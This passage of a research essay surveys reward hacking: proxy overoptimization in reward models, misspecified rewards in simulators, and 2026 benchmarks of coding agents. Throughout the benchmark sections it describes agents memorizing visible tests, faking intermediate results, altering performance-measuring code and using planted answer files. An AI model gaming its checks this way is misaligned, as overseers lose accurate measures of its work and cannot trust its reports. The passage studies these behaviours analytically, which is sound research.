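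The reward model may also have a point of matched capacity, where it can store just as much information as its training labels contain. A choice between two responses contains at most one bit, so 90,000 labels contain at most 90,000 bits. At the roughly 3.5 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, even a 3-million-parameter reward model could store over a hundred times as much. If that estimate applies here, all of Gao and colleagues' reward models were far past the match, and their steady improvement with size would be expected. But these models began as pretrained language models, so much of their capacity was already in use. Their training may also have been too short to memorize the labels.

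#### How much data the proxy needs

Gao and colleagues' reward models did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't. Above the 2,000-comparison threshold, all reward models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. But larger models didn't seem to cross the threshold with much less data. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to this experiment.

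They found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in the goal grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. The proof treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the scores can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information. The limit from data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy knows nothing about any others, so it can expect only an average score from them. The best of 2M normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average.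 (The full result also allows for the fact that only some responses are relevant to a given prompt.)

Extra data helps slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula also suggests keeping the divergence budget from going far above log M, because a larger budget can't raise the limit any further and exposes the policy to more of the proxy's errors.

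To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M 99.0%, √M 80% and M 57%. When the researchers added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better than √(log M). The data therefore strongly support slow, logarithmic growth, but support the square root less firmly.

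In these experiments, the researchers selected or reweighted responses from one fixed model and didn't train a policy, so the results don't show what happens when training produces responses that the original model would almost never write. The formula describes the best achievable gain, not the fall beyond the peak. The proof uses a proxy that gives each response its expected gold score given all the comparisons, which is the same correction that Smith and Winkler recommend against the optimizer's curse. Optimizing such a proxy harder doesn't lower the expected gold score, but real reward models don't come with that guarantee.

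The point where K equals log M is a match between optimization and data, and it marks roughly where to stop. The formula does not predict that the goal will be worst there, or that it will recover when K grows further.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, hoping to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the policy stop at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at a given divergence was no better than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

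Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. A policy can then get an enormous average reward by very rarely writing responses that the reward model vastly overrates, and the penalty for such a small change is tiny.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Under the initial policy, an error above a million has a probability of 10^−18. A new policy raises this probability to 10^−5 and otherwise behaves as before. These responses have an average error of about 1.5 million, so the average reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence is approximately the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it rose, 10^−5 × log(10^13), or about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, raising their average by 15 would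 take about 150 nats.

The new policy has a huge reward and a tiny penalty, but 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are no better or worse than before. So if the goal has a light tail, its average hardly changes, as in selection with heavy-tailed errors. But if the goal and error are both light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the goal improve without limit.

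The theorem shows that such bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, because a policy can then trade quality elsewhere for more extreme errors.

They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for token sequences that Starling overrates found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Writing the best sequence found 1% of the time would have required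 over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. If the errors are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the scores fell because the errors depend on the goal, since the features that most inflate a reward model's score may also make a response worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

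### An experiment that could show a recovery

None of these experiments shows a worst point at matched capacity followed by a recovery. The gold score often fell from its peak as training continued, but no group found that medium-sized policies did worse than both smaller and larger ones. Larger reward models improved results by changing the proxy, so those improvements can't count as recoveries.

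The experiments couldn't have identified the matched capacity anyway, because a reward score with no maximum can never be perfect. In a proper test, researchers would freeze one reward model and give full marks to every response that scores above a chosen threshold. They would then train perhaps ten sizes of policy from one family until each either got full marks on nearly every prompt or stopped improving. The smallest policy to succeed would have matched capacity. People, or judges unrelated to the reward model, would rate the responses, and several runs at each size would show how much the results vary by chance. They should also rate each policy before training, because larger policies start out better.

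Matched capacity predicts that the loss will be greatest at or near the smallest policy that reaches the threshold, and smaller in larger policies. Raising the threshold should move the worst point to larger policies, just as adding wrong labels moved the peak in Nakkiran and colleagues' image classifiers. The test should include runs with a KL penalty, which could play the same role as the minimum-norm rule in curve fitting by favouring the policy closest to the initial model among those that reach the threshold.

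The same policies should also be trained on the original score, without the threshold. If large policies recovered with the threshold but kept getting worse without it, the advice to add capacity would apply only to proxies that a system can fully satisfy.

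## Agents of increasing capability given a flawed reward

Hand-written rewards allow a cleaner test of whether extra capacity restores performance on the goal, because researchers can define the proxy and the goal exactly and keep both fixed while training agents of many sizes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran this test in four simulators in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Larger agents often scored better on the proxy and worse on the goal, and they report no size at which performance on the goal recovered.

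### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

The traffic simulator mixes cars that drive like humans with a few autonomous cars, whose acceleration the agent controls. In the pandemic simulator, which uses population data from Austin, Texas, the agent decides each day whether to raise, lower or maintain social distancing, which has five levels. In the diabetes simulator, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river full of enemies.

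Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Goal drops | Drop is sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty on acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty on lane changes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commuting time | yes | yes |
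| Traffic | speed counts only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | too little weight on health | no | no |
| Pandemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Diabetes | health risk replaces cost of treatment | yes | no |

The agent typically switched to a different strategy at a sudden drop, so the results of smaller agents gave little warning of it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Every detector they tested had at least one task on which it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

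They increased capability in three other ways. Longer training on Riverraid first improved performance on the goal and then worsened it. In the traffic simulator, letting the agent choose its acceleration more finely left the proxy score about the same but lowered performance on the goal. Testing more of the population in the pandemic simulator, which gives the agent better information about infections, had a similar but smaller effect. The more capable agents in these two simulators therefore weren't trading the goal for a higher proxy score.

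### A car that never merges

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp. The goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller networks let the autonomous car merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so no one on the highway had to brake. In the version that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses, the two rewards differ only in whether they include commute time or speed. Both also include acceleration, with a weight of 1, and the distance to the car ahead, with a weight of 0.1.

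Average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer, as a made-up example shows. Suppose twenty cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 700 metres to drive. If the car on the ramp merges, the others average 25 metres per second and it averages 20. The average speed is then 24.8 metres per second and the average commute 28 seconds. If the car waits on the ramp for five minutes, the others average 28 metres per second. The average speed rises to 26.7, but the average commute rises to at least 38 seconds. Stopping one car out of 21 lowers the proxy, average speed, by no more than that car's share of the average, while the average commute keeps getting longer as the car waits.

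The smaller networks did better on the goal only because they failed to find the strategy with the highest proxy score. If blocking the ramp gives the highest average speed, every network able to find the best policy for the proxy will block it, and a larger network cannot find a better one. So there is no obvious reason to expect networks larger than those tested to do better on the goal.

### How bad the drops are

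Some of the other drops depend heavily on how the researchers defined the goal. In the pandemic simulator, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse on the goal because the goal also counts the political cost of restricting people before they see signs of infection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives that cost the same weight as infections.

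The diabetes result is similar. Pan and colleagues estimated that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger agent's treatment lowered the patient's health risk but used enough extra insulin to cost more overall. This is a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but many patients would prefer the larger agent's treatment. The 2026 paper reverses the roles, using expected cost as the proxy and a measure of blood glucose as the goal.

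One of the Riverraid proxies rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and it did no harm to the goal, which was the game score. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying anywhere.

Pan and colleagues compared agents with each other, which shows a decline but not net harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared optimized agents with a base policy, a reasonable way of behaving before any optimization of the proxy. In traffic, this was a standard model of human driving. The proxy and the goal correlated under the base policy, yet optimizing the proxy left the goal below the base policy's level in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and in a language-model task.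 When they added a penalty for situations and actions that were rare under the base policy, training raised the goal above that level.

### Why the goal rises before it falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the rise and fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state of the world, giving later steps less weight. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, so for any reward function, expected reward increases fastest in one direction. The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

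A hypothetical cleaning robot divides its time between three activities. An hour on the open floor is worth 3 on the proxy and 2 on the goal. An hour under the furniture is worth 2 on the proxy and 3 on the goal, and an hour of idling is worth nothing on either. The robot starts with a third of its time on each activity, which averages 1.67 per hour on both the proxy and the goal.

The fastest way to raise the proxy is to cut idling and move most of that time to the open floor. Both measures improve until idling reaches zero, when the robot spends 60% of its time on the open floor and 40% under the furniture. The proxy is then 2.6 and the goal 2.4. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving time from under the furniture to the open floor. The proxy climbs to 3 and the goal falls to 2, which is still higher than at the start.

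Raising the proxy also raises the goal at first, provided their directions are less than 90° apart. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the goal. For the robot, this can happen only if the proxy and goal directions differ by more than 19°, and they differ by 38°. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, so later turns carry a greater risk of lowering the goal.

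This leads to a rule for stopping early when the designer doesn't know the goal but is sure that its direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. She should stop as soon as the proxy's rate of gain falls below sin θ times its rate in the interior of the polytope, because no goal within that angle can get worse before that point, but at least one can after it. For the robot, sin 38° is 0.62, and the rate drops to 0.33 of its earlier value at the turn, so the rule stops the robot there.

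The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every goal within the angle. If the goal had been identical to the proxy, the robot would have given up 0.4 of a possible 3 for nothing. In experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It can also fail completely if the designer sets θ too small.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial worlds with randomly generated rewards. Without early stopping, performance on the goal fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Their agents also didn't differ in size, but each run ended close to the best possible policy for the proxy, so greater capacity could hardly have reversed the decline.

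The geometry does allow the goal to recover along a single path. Suppose the robot has four activities worth 10, 9, 5 and 0 on the proxy and 3, 0, 3 and 0 on the goal. As it optimizes the proxy, its goal score rises from 1.5 to 1.88, falls to 1.67, then rises to 3. The recovery happens only because the activity that scores highest on the proxy is also one of the best for the goal, not because the robot has spare capacity.

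### Goldilocks' law

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a much more pessimistic result about very capable agents. It considers rewards that are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on outcomes, and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Each outcome has a true value between −1 and 1.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two baselines. The first is the value achieved by the best policy that contains no information about the environment or the goal. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there. The second is the value achieved by an agent that knows the environment perfectly but optimizes a reward unrelated to the goal. They expect this to be far worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world to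 suit an arbitrary purpose.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the goal that a proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v, u).

Here v is the threshold, and u is the value from optimizing an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The quantity p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. This probability matters because a proxy that identifies only one good outcome is useless if that outcome turns out to be impossible, so the proxy also has to rank roughly 1/p fallbacks, with good ones above bad ones.

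If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach an impossible requirement by supposing that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that a coding agent needs millions or billions of fallbacks. But they say D depends on how many bits it takes to identify a *safe* outcome. For that to take terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among all conceivable sequences of events, most of which are noise, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

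The proof also assumes that the values of outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether a similar one is. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into known classes of equal value, but the values of different classes are still independent. Both theorems assume that knowing which outcomes are achievable gives no information about which are good, and that nobody corrects the proxy once the agent is running. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual correction as one way to avoid the problem.

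The other solution is to limit how strongly the agent optimizes. A third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", proves that however little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure makes the agent do better than the best uninformed policy. A penalty for moving away from uninformed policies limits the pressure, and the theorem assumes that some of the best uninformed policies really are better than others. It doesn't show how to find a suitable combination.

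Goldilocks' law is nearly the reverse of matched capacity. Marklund and colleagues find the best results at an intermediate level of capability, where Sohl-Dickstein expects the worst. However, by capability they mean the pressure on an agent that already understands its environment, so their theorem doesn't directly concern network size.

### An economic model of finite evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model of workers who divide their effort among several tasks. An agent divides a limited amount of effort, B, among several dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns, but the evaluation covers only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that if the evaluation has any influence on the agent's behaviour, the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions it leaves out.

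Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is measured, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation and the goal influence the agent equally, the measured dimension has a weight of 1 in the agent's decisions and the unmeasured one a weight of 0.5. The agent then splits its effort 80 to 20. With 100 units of effort, total quality is 13.4 instead of the 14.1 that an even split would give.

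With 400 units, the split is the same, but total quality doubles to 26.8. More generally, in the proven part of the model, a more capable agent puts more effort into every dimension, including the unmeasured ones. So Wang and Huang have proved that a flawed evaluation causes a lasting shortfall from the ideal, but not that greater capability leads to worse results on the goal.

Wang and Huang offer only a conjecture about how increasing capability affects the designer's welfare. They suggest that above some capability threshold, B*, an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by improving it. Just above this threshold, the designer's welfare "may be decreasing" as capability grows. The argument assumes that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable, which Wang and Huang call plausible but not undeniable. The threshold also requires a condition that they haven't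 verified in general. They make no claim about what happens far above B*, so welfare could recover there, but the conjecture gives no reason to expect it to.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as an agent is given more tools. If every pair of tools can interact in its own way, ten tools produce at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred produce at least 5,050. An evaluation with two checks per tool would cover 36% of those dimensions for ten tools and 4% for a hundred.

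This doesn't follow from their main result. With the same weights and square roots as before, the agent loses 5.7% of the best achievable quality at 36% coverage, but only 1.7% at 4%. When the evaluation covers very little, the few measured dimensions draw little effort away from the many unmeasured ones.

### Whether a ceiling on the proxy makes the difference

Extra parameters removed the wild swings in curve fitting but produced the blocked ramp in the traffic simulator. This may be because training error cannot fall below zero, which leaves spare capacity for the minimum-norm rule to use, while a reward without a ceiling never leaves any spare capacity. None of these papers makes this comparison, so the explanation is an inference from their results.

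It needs correcting, because a ceiling on the proxy isn't enough to keep the goal from getting worse. Average speed has a physical limit, yet the larger networks still blocked the ramp. The rewards in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments are all bounded, but the goal still often declined. In the robot example, the proxy can't exceed 3, but only one way of dividing the time reaches 3, so a robot that reaches the ceiling has no choice about how to divide its time.

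Suppose instead that the robot gets full marks for any proxy score of at least 2.4. Many ways of dividing its time then earn full marks, and the goal ranges from 1.6 to 2.6 across them. The lowest value comes from spending 80% of the time on the open floor and idling for the rest, which is worse than where the robot started. If the robot chooses the division closest to its starting point, the goal is 2.24, compared with 2 when it maximizes the proxy without a cap. The benefit of the cap therefore depends on how the agent chooses among the divisions that earn full marks.

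The catastrophe theorem also depends on this choice. Marklund and colleagues assume that a highest-ranked outcome exists and allow ties, which their agent breaks by taking the first entry in a fixed list of possible results. If the agent instead preferred an uninformed policy whenever scores were tied, a proxy that gave every outcome the same reward would leave it lying on the floor like the untrained robot, which by definition isn't catastrophic. That proxy contains no information about the goal, so the theorem's lower bound would be false for this agent. The proxy is also useless, however, and it is unclear how much protection this tie-breaking rule would give if scoring well required real work.

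The effect of a reward ceiling also depends on where it is set. In the traffic example, merging gives an average speed of 24.8 metres per second and blocking the ramp gives 26.7. If the reward reached its maximum at 24, both actions would earn it, and an agent that preferred ordinary driving would merge. If the maximum required 26, only blocking the ramp would earn it. Greater capability could then restore the goal, because a more skilful agent might reach 26 by merging without slowing the other vehicles.

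Some recent results for language models fit this account. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), one model went back to reward hacking on medium and hard problems but kept solving problems legitimately when the mix was easier. A second model, with a lower success rate, still relapsed on the easier mix. In *SpecBench* (2026), both weak and strong coding agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but the stronger agents lost less on hidden tests.

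## Current AI models on tasks of increasing difficulty

If the matched capacity account is right, the harm from optimizing a proxy should depend on task difficulty as well as model size. A model has less spare ability on harder tasks, so the harm to the goal should grow as difficulty approaches the model's limit. Past that limit, the model can no longer score well on the proxy, and the harm should shrink again.

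Five benchmark studies from 2026 tested language models on tasks of varying difficulty. In most of them, the model worked as an agent, carrying out many steps with tools such as a command line. Four of the studies mainly counted how often models exploited flaws in the scoring. These counts alone don't show that results on the intended goal got worse.

### Coding agents that pass the visible tests

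*SpecBench* has agents write whole programs from a specification. The 30 tasks range from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. An agent can repeatedly run a visible set of tests, which check the program's features one at a time. A hidden set then checks whether the features work together, but requires nothing beyond the specification. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

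Models of every strength scored close to 100% on the visible tests, which serve as the proxy. The stronger models lost less on the hidden tests, as matched capacity predicts for systems with capacity to spare, but better programming skill alone could also explain this. Separating the two explanations would require a weak model that fails many visible tests yet does better on the hidden ones than a middling model. Nearly all the models scored too high on the visible tests for that comparison.

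Results on one task, writing a C compiler, cover a wider range. Programs that didn't work at all had a gap of zero, because they failed both sets of tests. One agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a program that memorized the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. A much larger compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision in a separate project, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones.

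The hidden-test scores don't get worse in the middle and then recover, because the useless programs are as bad as the memorizing one. A chart of these gaps would seem to show a peak there, since the gaps are small for both the useless programs and the best compiler. The supervised compiler also had an advantage, because its developers had used a public test collection that supplied 150 of the 299 hidden tests.

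Selection did reduce performance on the goal in the case of the memorizing program. The search kept whichever program had the highest visible score, so it replaced a compiler that passed 43% of the hidden tests with the memorizing program, which passed none. This is a decline from the peak but probably not net harm, because the search started from placeholder code that couldn't compile anything either.

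Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed in combination, which is why one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) don't count this pattern by itself as reward hacking, because ordinary programming mistakes produce it too. Much of what *SpecBench* calls a reward-hacking gap probably comes from unfinished software.

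The gap grew with the length of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among programs whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The relationship was loose, with an R² of 0.21, and the analysis identifies no length beyond which the gap shrinks again.

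In another experiment, the researchers made the proxy harder by adding visible tests that combined several features, and kept the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. The compiler result resembles the harm that extra training data can do to a network near its interpolation threshold, but the wider gap doesn't prove that the compiler got worse, because changing the visible tests also changes the visible score.

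More optimization didn't restore the goal either. In an earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, three models had 100 steps to speed up code for graphics processors. The proxy was the speed of a piece of code run on its own, and the goal was the speed of a full training job that used it. The share of tasks where the proxy improved exceeded the share where the goal improved by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. Agents often made a piece of code faster without speeding up the job, which widens the gap even if the job is no slower than it was at the start.

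### Harder work with the same shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied the difficulty of its tasks while keeping the available exploits fixed. Thirteen models did tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and making programs faster. They could do the work or take shortcuts, such as using answers left in nearby files, faking intermediate results or changing the code that measured their performance. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits. An honest solution typically took 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one.

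All thirteen models had a higher exploit rate on the hard version. The table shows seven of them, with the overall share of tasks each solved correctly.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
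| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The smallest rates come from very few episodes. Each model attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks. If all six steps of an instance count separately, that makes about 275 results, so a rate of 0.6% is one or two episodes. Thaman therefore doesn't claim that the rise is significant for either Claude model alone. The overall pattern is more convincing, because if rises and falls were equally likely, there would be thirteen rises out of thirteen only once in 8,192 times.

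The chains had up to seven tasks, so they could reveal a peak, which two levels of difficulty can't. The exploit rate jumped at five tasks, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. Thaman attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks, since the fifth step is the first whose result an agent can't check for itself. The slight fall afterwards is weak evidence of a peak, because each model attempted only five chains of each length.

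The exploits also may not have done much harm. The grader checks correctness separately, so a run can contain an exploit and still produce the right answer. When Thaman closed most of the shortcuts, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the exploits had kept the models from finding honest solutions, that share should have risen.

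#### Five levels of difficulty

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested five models at five levels of difficulty on Wordle (guessing a hidden word), the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks between pegs) and a sliding-tile puzzle. They planted an answer file and a bug in each game, and software recorded each time a model exploited either one. They made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, the Tower of Hanoi by increasing the disks from three to seven, and the tile puzzle by shuffling it more.

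For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each model played only ten games at each level, so a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and the individual curves are rough.

The hardest levels do far more than slightly reduce a model's surplus ability. Three disks need at least 7 moves and seven disks need at least 127, and solving Wordle in two guesses takes a lot of luck. A model with no realistic chance of honest success should be too weak for the task, so under matched capacity its extreme behaviour should fade. The shortcuts prevent this because they keep a perfect score achievable however hard the game becomes. Curve fitting has no separate shortcut, so a model too small to fit the data gets a bad proxy score.

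#### Less data to learn from

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) made honest work harder by giving agents less data. Seven agents built prediction models from artificial tables with 50 numeric columns and 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. Each table had a flaw that let an agent raise its score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. Two language models judged whether each agent's final solution relied on the flaw. On average across the tasks, the judges found reward hacking in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000.

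Prasad and colleagues suggest that the rate falls because more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn, and the formula for linear regression supports this. A table of 100 rows has 80 for training, and fitting 50 columns to 80 independent rows adds about 1.7 times the noise variance to the prediction error. With a table of 100,000 rows, the fit adds less than a thousandth of the noise variance. The small tables' disadvantage is probably larger in practice, because many rows in the two regression tasks are near copies of each other. So an honest linear model is fairly close to its interpolation threshold in the small tables, but the agent that builds it is not, because its capacity does not change with the size of the table.

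A small table can also make the shortcut more rewarding. In the third task the labels were coin flips, so an agent could beat 50% only by fitting the public labels. The best of 100 random sets of guesses would match about 77% of the 20 test labels in a small table, but only about 51% of the 20,000 in a large one. This is the optimizer's curse, and it might explain some of the decline in hacking with more data. Hacking didn't decline in another task, where an agent could look up part of the answer from related rows. Prasad and colleagues think the shortcut remained the easiest way to get a high score in that task.

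### When the shortcut is harder too

Roth's group also varied the difficulty of cheating while keeping the game, Wordle, the same. They placed the answer in the model's files at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt stated the answer's location, and at the hardest, the answer was in an encrypted file among many decoys. The hack rate fell as the answer became harder to find. Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, cheated in every game at the easiest level and never at any other.

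This may explain the results of Khalifa and colleagues, who found less hacking on a harder benchmark. They trained small open models on arithmetic puzzles, where a model could earn its reward either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the puzzle or its test. Then they gave three of the trained models programming problems, showing them at most three tests per problem. Another language model judged whether the solutions that passed those tests had exploited them.

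| Model after training | Exploits on HumanEval (easier) | Exploits on LeetCodeDataset (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

These are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they understate how much exploits fell relative to honest solutions. For every 100 passing solutions without an exploit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced about 61 with one on the easier benchmark and 16 on the harder one. If honest solutions were also rarer on the harder problems, exploits must have fallen by an even larger proportion. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that hacking is harder to carry out on those problems. That is plausible, but getting past three known tests isn't obviously much harder when the problem is difficult, so something else may also be involved.

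Most of these results fit Thaman's explanation that an agent is more likely to cheat when the shortcut takes less effort than the honest solution. Making the work harder raises the rate of cheating if the shortcut stays the same, and making the shortcut harder lowers it. This explanation doesn't require the agent's capacity to match anything.

Greater capability makes honest work easier, which reduces the reason to cheat, but it also makes shortcuts easier to find. A weak model may miss a well-hidden shortcut that a middling model finds and a strong model doesn't need. Cheating would then peak at middling capability, but for a different reason from the one Sohl-Dickstein gives. The weakest model should cheat most if the shortcut is obvious, and the strongest should cheat most if no model can do the task honestly.

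### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), in which Hägele, Gema and colleagues study whether a model that fails at difficult tasks keeps making the same mistake or makes a different one each time. They normally run the model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. They define error-incoherence as the variance's share of the total error.

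In their coding experiments, a failed software test counts as an error of 1 and a passed test as 0. If a model passes a particular test with probability p, its average result is p and the target is 1. Therefore

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A model that always fails has an error of 1, all of it bias. If it passes half the time, the bias and variance terms are both 0.25, and its incoherence is 50%. If it passes 90% of the time, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09, and its incoherence is 90%.

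For a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from always failing to sometimes succeeding becomes more incoherent. Across several tests, incoherence is the average pass rate, weighted toward the tests the model fails most often. It can fall when a model masters tests it used to pass only sometimes, because the errors that remain are the consistent ones.

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini made errors that were less consistent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though their accuracy was similar. The pass-rate formula can't easily explain this result.

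#### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, they used Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They sorted questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Performance generally improved with model size, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

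The rise on hard questions may have occurred because larger models began to get some answers right that smaller models always got wrong, so it doesn't mean that larger models did worse. For multiple-choice questions the researchers used a different formula, based on KL divergence, but they report similar results with other ways of splitting the error. Matched capacity would predict a range of model sizes where performance gets worse before it recovers, but the researchers describe a steady improvement.

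The variance that Hägele and colleagues measure also differs from the variance that peaks in double descent. In curve fitting, variance measures how much retraining on new data changes a model's predictions. They instead sample repeated answers from one trained model, changing the random seed and sometimes the example questions in the prompt. Sohl-Dickstein's ten-parameter curve would give the same wild prediction on every run, so all of its error would count as bias in their measure. A rise in the variance they measure is therefore not evidence of an interpolation peak, and a peak could occur without such a rise.

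#### Imitating an optimizer

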